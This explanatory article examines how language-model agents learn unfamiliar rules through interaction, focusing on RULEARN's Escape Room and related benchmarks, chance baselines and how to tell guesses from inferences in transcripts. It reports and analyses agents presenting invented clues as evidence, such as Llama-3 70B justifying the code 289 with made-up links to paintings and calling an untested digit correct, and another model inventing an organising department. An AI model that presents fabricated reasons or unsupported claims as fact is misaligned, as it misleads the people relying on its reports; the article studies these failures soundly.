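# How language-model agents guess and hallucinate when they must learn an unfamiliar rule by interaction

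## How an agent learns a hidden rule, and the claim that it guesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, turns its output into actions. The harness sends the model a description of a situation and a list of possible actions. The model picks one, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record, which the model receives at its next step. Agents that book flights or repair code work this way, and they mostly act on things whose behaviour they learned in training. Sometimes, though, the environment follows a hidden rule, a regularity that nobody has told the agent about, and the agent has to discover it by trying actions and observing the results.

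In *IDEA*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on RULEARN, a set of puzzles they built in which an agent must learn an unfamiliar rule by interaction. They also built an agent, IDEA, that writes down a hypothesis and works from it. They reported that agents without such a hypothesis tended to make up answers or guess.

### Learning by acting

Most earlier tests of rule learning gave the model a fixed set of examples and asked for the rule. A model that fails such a test has failed at inference, because it already had all the evidence it needed. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must also gather the evidence itself.

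Suppose a machine joins two strings of letters, and the agent has seen that entering XY and then Z produces ZXY. The machine may always put the second string in front, or it may put the shorter one in front. Both rules fit this example, so the agent can't tell which is right by thinking about it further. But it can test them by entering C and then BA, which produces BAC if the second string goes in front and CBA if the shorter one does. Entering BA and then C would use an action without showing which of the two rules is right, because both produce CBA.

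An agent can reason well from its observations and still fail because it made the wrong ones. He and colleagues also argue that gathering information, forming a rule and applying it depend on each other, because the current hypothesis guides the next action and the result of that action changes the hypothesis. They criticize earlier interactive tests for treating these as separate objectives. In the 2024 version, an agent had about 15 actions per puzzle, not counting looking around, and too many wrong answers changed the puzzle.

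### The three RULEARN puzzles

The Function Operator is the one where school knowledge helps. The agent faces a computer that holds one or more functions of x, and it must find the single-digit whole numbers that appear in them as coefficients. It knows how many terms each function has, which unknown letters appear in it, and which elementary functions the puzzle uses somewhere, out of a stock of seven (a constant, x, −x, x², |x|, 1/x and sin x). It does not know which goes where. One of the puzzles that He and colleagues describe has

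F₁(x) = a·sin(x) + b/x and F₂(x) = a·x², with a = 3 and b = 2.

Entering 1 and then 2 into F₂ gives 3 and 12. Doubling the input quadruples the output, which suggests x², so a is 3. Entering π into F₁ makes the sine zero and leaves b/π, about 0.64, so b is 2. The agent then types the numbers into the lock on a door.

The Escape Room uses a rule made up for the test, so that a model cannot recall it from its training data. The agent is in an art gallery and needs a three-digit code to get out. A note on the floor tells it to focus on one colour, say blue. Inspecting a painting reveals its type (watercolour, oil or acrylic) and its colour. Each digit of the code is the number of blue paintings of one type. In one gallery, four of the seven paintings are blue (two oils, one acrylic and one watercolour), so the code is 211.

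After a wrong code the door shows which digits were right, but after three wrong codes the colour and the code change, which makes it hard to get out by trial and error. If every digit were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, an agent that ignored the paintings and used only the door's feedback would succeed within three tries about 2.7% of the time (0.3 cubed). Real codes are counts of paintings and tend to be small numbers, so an agent could improve its odds by guessing low. Some galleries also spread their paintings over several rooms, and an agent that never leaves the first room will count wrong.

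The Reactor is the string-joining machine from above. The agent must produce a target string, using an unlimited supply of single letters and any strings it has already made. Each puzzle follows one of four rules, and the letters have no special properties.

| Rule | What the reactor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple concatenation | Joins the strings in the order given | ABC + DE = ABCDE |
| Reverse concatenation | Puts the second string in front | ABC + DE = DEABC |
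| Middle insertion | Puts the shorter string into the middle of the longer one | ABC + DE = ABDEC |
| Prefix replacement | Keeps the front of the longer string, attaches the shorter one, and returns the cut-off tail as a second product | ABC + DE = ADE + BC |

When the longer string has an odd number of letters, middle insertion puts the shorter one just to the right of the centre, and when the strings are equally long, it puts the second into the first. Prefix replacement has exceptions in which the reactor joins the strings, such as AB + CD = ABCD.

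An agent starts with one sample reaction and has to work out the hidden rule. It then has to plan how to use the rule to reach the target. In one puzzle the target is CADEA and the rule is reverse concatenation, so the agent must build the string from the end. A and E make EA, adding D makes DEA, adding A makes ADEA, and adding C makes CADEA. Starting from the first letter would produce the string backwards.

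The first version of the benchmark had 20 puzzles of each type, and a later version had 300 in total. In every type, the agent states its rule in ordinary language rather than a formal notation, because fixing the form of the rule in advance would have told the agent something about it.

### Abduction, deduction and induction

The names for the steps of this process come from the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). He first treated abduction, deduction and induction as three kinds of inference. By 1903, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he saw them as three stages of any inquiry. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Deduction works out what must follow if the hypothesis is true. Induction tests those consequences.

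In the gallery with seven paintings, suppose the agent has learned from the door that the first digit is 2. It notices that there are two blue oils and infers by abduction that the digits may count blue paintings by type, which would explain the 2. If so, it can deduce that the other two digits are both 1, because there is one blue acrylic and one blue watercolour. It then tests the hypothesis by entering 211 and seeing how the door responds, which is induction. Peirce thought deduction the most secure of the three and the least productive of new ideas, and abduction the reverse.

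In Peirce's schema for abduction, a surprising fact C is observed, C would be a matter of course if A were true, and so there is reason to suspect A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that A already appears in the second premise, so anyone using the schema must have thought of A beforehand. The schema can justify taking an idea seriously, but it can't supply the idea. A prompt that tells a model to form an explanatory hypothesis seems to have much the same limit, since the candidate rule still has to come from what the model has learned.

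IDEA uses Peirce's terms loosely. Its "deduction" is the step in which the agent plans how to test its hypothesis or use it to reach the goal. A plan may rest on a deduced prediction ("if the second string goes in front, C and BA will give BAC"), but the decision to run that reaction doesn't follow from any rule. The paper's "induction" is the step in which the agent revises its hypothesis after new results.

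*From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a later paper by two of the same authors, defines the terms more strictly. In it, induction only raises or lowers confidence in a hypothesis, or picks among existing ones. Someone who has seen 99 white swans in Texas and then meets a black one in New York uses induction to retreat from "all swans are white" to "almost all swans are white". Moving to "all swans in Texas are white" is abduction, because it introduces a new idea. By that standard, a Reactor agent that replaces "the first string goes in front" with "the second string goes in front" has performed abduction again, although the IDEA procedure classes this step as induction. The looser senses are enough for most work on agents, where abduction means proposing a rule, deduction means deriving a plan or prediction from it, and induction means revising it in light of the results.

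### The claim

The claim about guessing concerns the Escape Room puzzles. Agents that knew the counting rule solved about 80% of them, while baseline agents, which acted on their record of past observations without an explicit hypothesis, solved far fewer. In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, He and colleagues attributed the gap to a tendency to "hallucinate when faced with fictitious rules". They wrote that the agents were "often resorting to random guesses if not guided by a hypothesis". The agents referred to relevant context but often failed to apply it correctly, which resulted in "random password generation", according to the paper.

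That is at least four claims:

1. Unfamiliar rules bring on hallucination.
2. Agents without a hypothesis guess at random.
3. Agents cite the relevant context but misapply it.
4. Having a hypothesis reduces the failure.

They need different evidence, and some of them lack it. Guessing also differs from hallucinating. A guess is an answer that does not follow from the agent's evidence. A hallucination is a statement that the agent presents as fact, or as resting on the evidence, when the evidence does not support it. An agent that says it is guessing is therefore not hallucinating.

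The evidence for misapplied context is the most direct, because He and colleagues print a transcript. In it, Llama-3 70B, a model from Meta, is in the gallery whose code is 211. The agent had inspected all seven paintings and tried 123, with every digit wrong, and then 258, with only the 2 right. Next it proposed 289. It cited the note about blue and tied the digits to four paintings, all of which were blue, matching the 2 to a coast or a winter scene, the 8 to a night sky and the 9 to an arctic view. Nothing about a painting of a night sky yields an 8. The agent also called 8 the "correct second digit", though no feedback from the door had confirmed it. This is hallucination by any reasonable definition, even though the agent cited the correct clue.

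The guess of 289 was random only in its last two digits. The agent kept the 2 that the door's feedback had confirmed and dropped the 5 that the feedback had ruled out, and 289 was consistent with all the feedback up to then. But the agent ignored the number of paintings.

One transcript cannot show how often agents guess at random, and the paper appears to give no count. It reports success rates, the number of repeated actions, how often agents solved a puzzle with and without revising their hypothesis, and a handful of examples. The claim that agents guess at random is an inference from the low success rate and from reading transcripts. But an agent might also fail because it miscounts, has the right idea but puts the digits in the wrong order, or never visits the other rooms. The baseline agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o repeated itself only about 0.1 times per Escape Room puzzle, compared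 with about 4 times per Reactor puzzle. This doesn't show whether it was guessing at random, because with a thousand possible codes even a random guesser would seldom enter the same one twice.

The link to unfamiliar rules rests mainly on a contrast between the Escape Room and the Function Operator, where He and colleagues think mathematics gives the agent more concrete guidance. That seems plausible, but the two puzzles differ in more than familiarity. The agent gets a cryptic note in the Escape Room, while in the Function Operator it gets a list of the elementary functions used, which greatly narrows the search. A cleaner comparison would keep the puzzle the same and change only whether the model could have seen the rule before.

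The IDEA agent, which writes down a hypothesis, raised overall success by roughly 10% with the three stronger models, though the two smallest did slightly worse with it. Success is again only a proxy for whether the agent guesses less. A written hypothesis evidently does not rule out hallucination, since the agent had one in three of the four "hallucination examples" in an appendix to a later version of the paper. Most people would call some of those reasoning errors, such as continuing with a rule that the last experiment had just contradicted, so the paper uses "hallucination" broadly.

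He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to have become more careful about this claim. The final version of *IDEA*, dated May 2025 and published in conference proceedings that July, words it more weakly, and the abstract mentions neither guessing nor hallucination. The paper tests only models available in 2024, namely GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemma-7B and two sizes of Llama 3. Any later model would have to be tested to find out whether the claim holds for it.

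## Testing with rules the model cannot recall

An agent can infer a puzzle's rule and still fail the puzzle. It can also succeed without inferring the rule, by remembering it from training or by trying answers until one works. A success rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so whether a test measures inference depends on how its builder chooses the rule and what they compare the agent with.

### Making up the rule

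The hidden rule should be fictitious, like the one in the Escape Room. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models can recall published scientific formulas. They described the input and output variables of 118 problems to fourteen models, without giving any data, and asked each model for each formula five times. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of the five attempts matched it. Eleven of the formulas were recalled by all fourteen models, and 46 were recalled by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%.

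The same audit works for any test of this kind. If an agent often states the right rule before it has observed anything, it either remembers the rule or has too few plausible rules to choose from.

Disguising a well-known rule does not reliably stop a model from recalling it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports an experiment with tic-tac-toe in which each square became a number from 1 to 9, so that three in a row became three numbers adding up to 15. Models played about as well under such disguises as in the ordinary game, and their reasoning showed that they often recognized the game.

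Invented rules can also end up in a model's training data once they are published. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, had agents complete every level of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is newer than the games, so its training data may include them. RULEARN now has the same problem because He and colleagues put their code and data online. Anyone testing a current model on RULEARN should write new rules.

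### Application, evidence, search and difficulty

To test whether an agent could apply the rule if it knew it, He and colleagues ran an oracle-rule agent, which they told the true rule. The difference between its score and the baseline agent's score estimates how much having to discover the rule lowers performance. Without this control, it would be easy to mistake bad arithmetic or bad planning for bad inference.

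The evidence must also be sufficient to identify the rule. If three rules fit everything the agent could have observed, it may reason well and still choose the wrong one. In the benchmark HERO'S JOURNEY (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a warrior must work out from accounts of earlier quests which weapon defeats which guardian. Suppose the accounts show only that a ranger who is a prophet falls to a large red weapon and a captain who is a chirurgeon falls to a short purple one. The warrior can't tell from these whether "ranger" determines the size, the colour or neither. The benchmark therefore includes accounts in which one trait changes while the other stays the same. In RULEARN the agent gathers its own evidence, so the designer can't guarantee that it will have enough.

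A limit on attempts keeps the agent from succeeding by exhaustive search. RULEARN caps the agent at 15 actions, and the Escape Room's changing code has the same effect. He et al. chose 15 because the models' success rates did not improve with more actions. But people were still solving more puzzles at that point, so the cap probably lowers the human scores.

The human comparison helps check that the puzzles are solvable and clearly explained. Fifty people, recruited from the researchers' own university, each tried three RULEARN puzzles, and five people tried each puzzle. They had to follow the IDEA procedure by stating a hypothesis and a plan. He and colleagues think people solve such problems this way anyway, but the requirement makes the participants' results more comparable with those of the IDEA agent than with those of the baseline agent, which had no such procedure.

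### RULEARN with and without the rule

The final version of the RULEARN paper gives these success rates for GPT-4o and for people:

| Puzzle | GPT-4o, told the rule | GPT-4o, baseline agent | People, not told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function Operator | 77% | 62% | 66% |
| Escape Room | 91% | 45% | 56% |
| Reactor | 30% | 23% | 68% |

When GPT-4o had to discover the rule, it lost half of its successes in the Escape Room, compared with a fifth in the Function Operator. This is the best evidence in RULEARN that fictitious rules are harder for a model to learn. He et al. also saw more hallucination in the Escape Room and the Reactor. They think this is probably because training data contains few scenarios like these.

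But the Reactor's rules are fictitious too, and GPT-4o lost only about a quarter of its successes there. With 100 puzzles of each type, the seven-point drop could easily be due to chance. In the Reactor, GPT-4o mainly struggled to use the rule. People who had to discover the rule solved more than twice as many puzzles as GPT-4o did when it was given the rule.

The gaps are also hard to compare, because telling the agent the rule removes a different amount of work in each puzzle. In the Escape Room, an agent that knows the rule only has to find and count the paintings. In the Function Operator, the agent gets the form of each function but must still choose inputs and calculate the coefficients. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse there with the forms (7%) than without them (13%), so the oracle-rule score is not a reliable upper limit for a weak model.

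The puzzles also differ in more than familiarity, since the Escape Room gives the agent a much vaguer clue. People failed the Escape Room 44% of the time, which suggests that the puzzle is hard to work out from the clue. Their 11-point lead over the baseline agent is uncertain because it rests on about 50 attempts. RULEARN shows that GPT-4o often failed to find this rule, but it can't show that unfamiliarity was the reason.

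### Changing the names

The card game Eleusis seems to allow a cleaner comparison than RULEARN does. The player must discover a secret rule by playing cards and seeing which ones the game accepts. Hugging Face turned the game into a benchmark with 26 rules and measured each rule's complexity from the code that implements it. Models succeeded less often on more complex rules (the correlation between complexity and success was −0.67). "Only face cards" and "only ace, 2 and 3" are equally complex by this measure, but Hugging Face reports that models find the face-card rule easier because face cards are a familiar category.

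The two rules are also matched in how many cards they accept, 12 of the 52, which matters because rules about rare cards take longer to confirm. For example, "only aces" was harder to find than "only even ranks", although it is simpler. Hugging Face gives no scores for the matched pair, and "only ace, 2 and 3" is missing from its list of the 26 rules, so the example looks more like an illustration than a measurement. The explanation is plausible, but somebody would have to run both rules to confirm it.

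HERO'S JOURNEY does include such a comparison. Zheng and colleagues draw all its names from a word list, which can hold either meaningful words ("dragon-blooded") or nonsense ("krev_A"). The rule itself is invented in both cases. A guardian has a class and a role, and these determine the right weapon in one of four ways:

- **Additive:** class and role each contribute a number, and the sum is the weapon's size.
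- **Compositional:** class determines the size and role determines the colour.
- **Conditional:** class determines whether role controls the size or the colour.
- **Override:** class determines the size, except that one role always requires the same weapon.

In four more task types, the same structures determine an extra step in the quest, such as performing a ritual or drinking a potion, and in some types also when or how often to do it. The agent reads accounts that contain enough evidence to infer the rule, mixed with four irrelevant ones, and then must apply the rule in a quest against a new guardian. Unlike an agent in RULEARN, it doesn't have to decide which evidence to collect.

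Zheng and colleagues set the action budget at exactly what brute force would cost. If there are *n* possible answers, the agent has enough actions for *n* complete attempts. An agent that succeeds on attempt *t* scores

(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1),

which is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. Failure also scores 0. With five possible answers, succeeding on the second attempt is worth 0.375.

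This penalizes brute force, but an agent that tries the answers in random order will sometimes find the right one early. Under the formula, it would score 0.23 on average with nine possible answers and 0.42 with three. The table lists this average alongside the scores of the two strongest models and of people.

| Task | Possible answers | Random order | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
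| Weapon, additive | 5 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Weapon, compositional | 9 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Weapon, conditional | 6 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Weapon, override | 4 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Extra step, additive | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Extra step, compositional | 4 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Extra step, conditional | 3 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Extra step, override | 4 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

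The better model beat the human average on three of the four weapon tasks, even though the rules were fictitious. On the other weapon task and most of the extra-step tasks, the two models did about as well as random search or worse. The other four models, Qwen3.5-27B, Olmo3.1-32B-Instruct, Llama-4-Maverick and Gemini-3.1-Flash, did worse on average. Across all eight tasks, people led GPT-OSS-120B by 13 points on this score and by 30 points when Zheng and colleagues asked for the rule in words.

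The study had only seven human participants, and it limited each model reply to 512 tokens (pieces of words), which leaves little room for reasoning. These results probably understate what current models can do.

Zheng and colleagues also varied how much of the necessary evidence the accounts contained, to check whether success came from inference. On several tasks, the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B rose until the evidence was sufficient and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring the rule. On the conditional weapon task, the scores instead matched the chance of succeeding by copying a weapon from one of the accounts.

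Replacing the meaningful names with nonsense made almost no difference. GPT-5.4-mini's scores changed by less than 0.02 on both groups of tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13 higher with nonsense names on the weapon tasks. Zheng and colleagues point out that their rules follow no real-world logic, so meaningful names can't help and may mislead. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) similarly rewrote a potion-brewing game with acrobatic moves and then with made-up words. Their conclusions about how models choose goals held in every version.

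Names do matter when they suggest a way of working. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same stages and types of action but different stories. Agents talked to people most in the disease outbreak, read documents most in the computer fault and ran tests most in the murder mystery. For two of the three models, agents that favoured the typical action more strongly tended to succeed less often in the outbreak and the mystery. This is a correlation, and the models were fairly old (GPT-4o among them). Still, all three stories are familiar, so familiarity may lead an agent to collect the wrong evidence.

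### Changing the rule

Testing whether an unfamiliar rule is harder requires changing the rule while keeping the rest of the task the same. Nonsense names in HERO'S JOURNEY don't do this, because its rule is unfamiliar whatever the names are. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of a set of scientific laws with an altered version that has the same inputs, measurements and limits on experiments. Some of the original laws are classical ones that any model would know, and others come from papers published after the models' training data ended.

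Given four observations they had not chosen, nine models found the exact formula of the classical laws 58.6% of the time on average. Every model scored zero on the altered classical laws. On the recent laws, the models averaged 21.3% for the originals and 8.9% for the altered versions.

The recent laws are a useful control because a model can't have memorized either version, yet the altered one was still harder to find. The alterations change exponents, add nonlinear terms and make inputs interact, so they may well make a law harder to find whether or not it is familiar. That added difficulty can't easily explain the whole fall from 58.6% to zero, much of which must come from models no longer being able to recall the answer. Prior knowledge may also interfere, since models did worse on altered versions of laws they knew than on altered versions of laws they didn't, though the two groups contained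 different laws. Four observations also may not be enough to determine an unfamiliar formula exactly. If so, prior knowledge was supplying information that the observations lacked, and the drop in accuracy without it is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when models could choose their own experiments. The researchers added new terms to published formulas, then gave half marks for finding the published part and full marks for the complete law. GPT-6 averaged 72%, but twelve of the other thirteen models averaged between 42% and 59%, about what they would have earned by submitting the published formula every time.

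The clearest evidence that prior knowledge interferes comes from a simpler task without interaction. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), models had to infer an order from statements about pairs, such as comparisons of US states by population. The stated order either matched the real one or reversed it, but the logic was the same. Models that answered directly were more accurate when the order matched. When they reasoned first, accuracy on the reversed orders recovered, and items further apart in the order took more reasoning. If the same holds for agents, a rule that contradicts a model's prior knowledge should do the most harm when the model acts with little reasoning.

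Many other benchmarks use rules that contradict expectations. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the rules of a survival game in ways that defy common sense, and every method tested struggled. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents investigate simulated worlds with altered laws of motion, and the strongest of eleven models passed only half of them. Unfamiliarity may not be the cause of these low scores, because the same agents might fail in equally complicated worlds with ordinary physics. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) partly addresses this problem by including one normal scene alongside 14 scenes that each have a single altered law.

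Current models can learn some counterintuitive rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with novel or counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each agent played a game five or ten times and could learn from earlier attempts. On a common scale, Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average best score of 80.1. The best of the 21 to 30 students who played each game averaged 84.3, and the top five averaged 75.1. An agent that could only guess would not score this close to the best players.

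Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the characters or layout change between attempts but the rule stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then improved less than half as fast as it did when the same game repeated, while Claude Opus 5 slowed only slightly. Some weaker agents had learned which action worked in one game but not why it worked, so they kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu changed.

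### Why an unfamiliar rule might lead to invented answers

One possible mechanism is that a model gives a typical answer when a question is unfamiliar. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) traces this to finetuning, the further training that teaches a model how to respond. Some training questions are about facts the model hasn't learned, and these can teach it only what answers to such questions usually look like. In the experiments, the more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to that pattern. As questions grew less familiar, models either guessed at random or abstained, depending on the reward used in training.

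If this carries over to agents, unfamiliarity triggers the failure, but training determines whether the agent guesses or admits ignorance. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not involve agents that could look for more evidence. RULEARN's logs could be used to check whether agents fall back on a typical answer. If they do, they should enter the same few wrong codes in galleries with different paintings. The Llama-3 70B agent whose transcript He and colleagues print began with 123, a very typical code, but one example is not enough to establish a pattern.

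Another possibility is that the model recognizes too much and imports the rule of a familiar game. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing unfamiliar games, in which both had scored below 1%. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common failures:

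- **A correct observation without a general rule.** Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it.
- **A rule from another game.** The models explained what they saw as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout and wasted actions on testing that idea.
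- **A lucky success that hardened a wrong rule.** Opus solved the first level of one game while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, and on the next level it led the agent astray for good.

An agent that plays another game as if it were Breakout acts consistently on a wrong hypothesis, which looks quite different from random guessing. In *Workspace Optimization*, Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues (2026) describe the danger as a feedback loop. Knowledge of arcade games lets a model become competent within a few hundred moves if it fits the game, but if it misleads the model, each further action reinforces the misreading. They offer this as a reason for their agent's design and do not measure it.

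ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and it had no matching games with familiar rules, so its analysis can't show that borrowed rules caused the low scores. The GPT-5.5 recordings also came from a special mode that prompted the model to describe how it was interpreting the game, which may have led it to make more comparisons with known games.

Some of the confusion may have come from the test harness rather than from unfamiliar rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than the two ARC Prize had studied, therefore had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the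 model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The rules were just as unfamiliar as before, so it makes sense to check what the harness lets an agent remember before blaming its wrong answers on an unfamiliar rule.

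## Telling a guess from an inference in a transcript

An agent can enter a wrong code even when the harness has kept its whole record. The transcript may then show how the agent arrived at the code, but the code alone won't. For example, an agent in the art gallery that enters 123 first may have typed the first code that came to mind. Or it may have counted two blue oils, one blue acrylic and one blue watercolour, realized that it didn't know which type came first, and chosen 123 because the door's response would settle the order.

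### Four things that look alike

An answer is an inference if someone else could work it out from the agent's stated rule and its record, though it can still be wrong. For example, an agent that counts all seven paintings by type gets four oils, two acrylics and one watercolour, and might enter 421. That answer ignores the note about blue, but it isn't a guess. Arbitrary answers, informed guesses, probes and invented clues can all look like inferences.

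An answer is arbitrary if nothing in the record favours it over the alternatives. A researcher can test for this by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. If the model keeps entering the same codes when the gallery has different paintings and everything else is unchanged, the paintings had no influence. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of test convenient by freezing the record just before a decision and asking a model only for the next action, so nobody has to replay the whole episode. It also uses a model to rewrite parts of the frozen record to produce new test cases.

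An informed guess is based on some of the evidence and otherwise left to chance. A reader can check for a guess by listing every answer that fits the evidence. If there are many and the agent has no valid reason for preferring the one it chose, it is guessing, however well that answer fits.

A probe is an action taken to get information from its result. Before seeing the result, the agent should be able to say what different results would mean. If it says nothing, an analyst can still check whether two rules that remain possible predict different feedback. Re-entering a rejected code fails this test unless the correct code has changed since. He et al. print a transcript in which an agent had worked out the correct rule but still entered 101 twice, which didn't help. But repetition alone doesn't identify a guesser. People repeated an action 1.6 times per Escape Room puzzle on average, far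 more often than the GPT-4o baseline agent did.

An invented clue is a claim about the evidence that the evidence doesn't support. A reader can find one by looking for the line in the record that supports each factual claim. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent asked a coworker for a list of people at a meeting, and the coworker asked which department had organized it. The record didn't contain the answer. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user.

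An invented clue is a fault in the agent's reasons, so it can appear with any kind of answer. For example, an agent may make a sensible guess and then make up a reason for it.

### The code 289

Llama-3 70B did this when it entered 289 in the gallery whose code is 211. The table shows how many codes were still possible at each point, first given only the door's feedback, then also assuming that the digits count the blue paintings by type.

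| Entries so far | Codes that fit the feedback | Codes that also fit the counting hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 211, 121, 112 |
| 123 (every digit wrong) | 729 | 211 |
| 258 (only the 2 right) | 64 | 211 |

After 258, the first digit had to be 2. The second could be anything except 2 and 5, and the third anything except 3 and 8, which left 8 × 8 = 64 codes. Under the counting hypothesis, 123 was already enough to determine the code, because the door rejected 1 as the first digit, which eliminated both 121 and 112. An agent that had counted the blue paintings could therefore have left on its second try.

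The agent entered 289 instead. A code chosen at random would fit the feedback only 6.4% of the time, so the agent had probably used the feedback. But 63 other codes fit equally well, and nothing in the record favours 289 over them. The 8 and 9 cannot be counts of paintings, because the gallery has only seven.

The agent called 8 the correct second digit, though it had tried 8 only in third place, where the door had rejected it. Perhaps it meant that it now believed 8 was correct, but it used the same wording for the 2, which the door had confirmed, and for the 9, which it had never tried. It may have moved the 8 from third place to second as a Mastermind player would. Feedback in Mastermind can show that a value belongs in another position, but this door's feedback can't.

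The entry 289 would have been a poor probe. The agent knew that one more failure would change the code, so anything it learned from the entry about the remaining digits would have been immediately useless. It also didn't say what it hoped to learn. The entry is best described as an informed guess that the agent justified with invented clues.

The set-up may be partly responsible. In galleries where all the paintings are in view, He and colleagues list only two actions, entering a code and trying to force the door, so an agent with no idea what the code is will probably enter one anyway. The prompt then asked what the agent thought the password was and told it to give a reason. The agent could have written that it was guessing, but the prompt didn't ask it to say so. The prompt also used 123 as an example of how to format an answer. If the agent saw the same example when it entered its first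 code, it may have copied it.

### What chance would achieve

To judge a success rate, one needs to know how often an agent would succeed without the rule. Suppose each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Finding one code among 1,000 takes log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The door confirms or rejects each digit separately, and each has a one in ten chance of being right, so a first entry yields on average

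3 × (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 1.4 bits.

In the gallery with seven paintings, the counting hypothesis cuts the possibilities from 1,000 to three before the agent enters anything. This provides 8.4 bits of information, about six times as much as the first entry does.

Without the paintings, an agent's best strategy is to keep every digit the door confirms and replace every digit it rejects with an untried value, which gives the agent the 2.7% chance of success within three tries. The code changes after every third failure, so 15 entries give the agent five rounds, and the probability that it opens the door in at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.027)⁵ ≈ 13%.

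| Strategy | Success within 3 entries | Success within 15 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes, ignoring feedback | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Systematic elimination, digits 0 to 9 | 2.7% | 13% |
| Systematic elimination, digits 0 to 4 | 22% | 70% |
| Counting blue paintings, order unknown | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the agent spends all 15 actions on codes and that each new code is independent of the last. When the paintings hang in several rooms, walking between rooms uses up some actions. The last row also assumes that the agent has seen every painting and counted correctly.

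The row for digits 0 to 4 shows how much an agent could gain by guessing low if codes contained only those five digits, all equally likely, and the agent knew this. Real codes don't fit these assumptions exactly, but because a gallery has only 3 to 13 paintings, an agent that merely favoured small numbers could do much better than 13% without ever finding the rule.

In the first version of the paper, each model made 100 attempts at the Escape Room, five at each of 20 puzzles. The confidence intervals that He and colleagues report imply that the baseline agent succeeded 21 times with GPT-4o, 19 with Llama-3 70B, 9 with Llama-3 8B, 3 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 with Gemma-7B. An agent entering only random codes would succeed once or twice in 100 attempts. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B therefore can't have been entering random codes all the time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma-7B might have been.

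It is less clear that the two stronger models beat systematic elimination, which would achieve 13%. The 95% interval for GPT-4o is 14% to 30%, so its lower end is just above that figure, and the interval for Llama-3 70B starts at 12.5%. Both intervals treat the 100 attempts as independent, but five attempts at the same puzzle probably aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

An agent could score about 20% by never finding the rule but eliminating digits sensibly, or by finding the rule in a fifth of the puzzles and entering nonsense in the rest. The score can't distinguish these two agents, but their transcripts would look quite different.

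### Why a model's random guess is not random

The calculations above treat a guess as a random draw. A language model does draw each token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. One might therefore expect a model with no reason to prefer any number to spread its answers evenly.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports similar problems across 11 models and 15 probability distributions.

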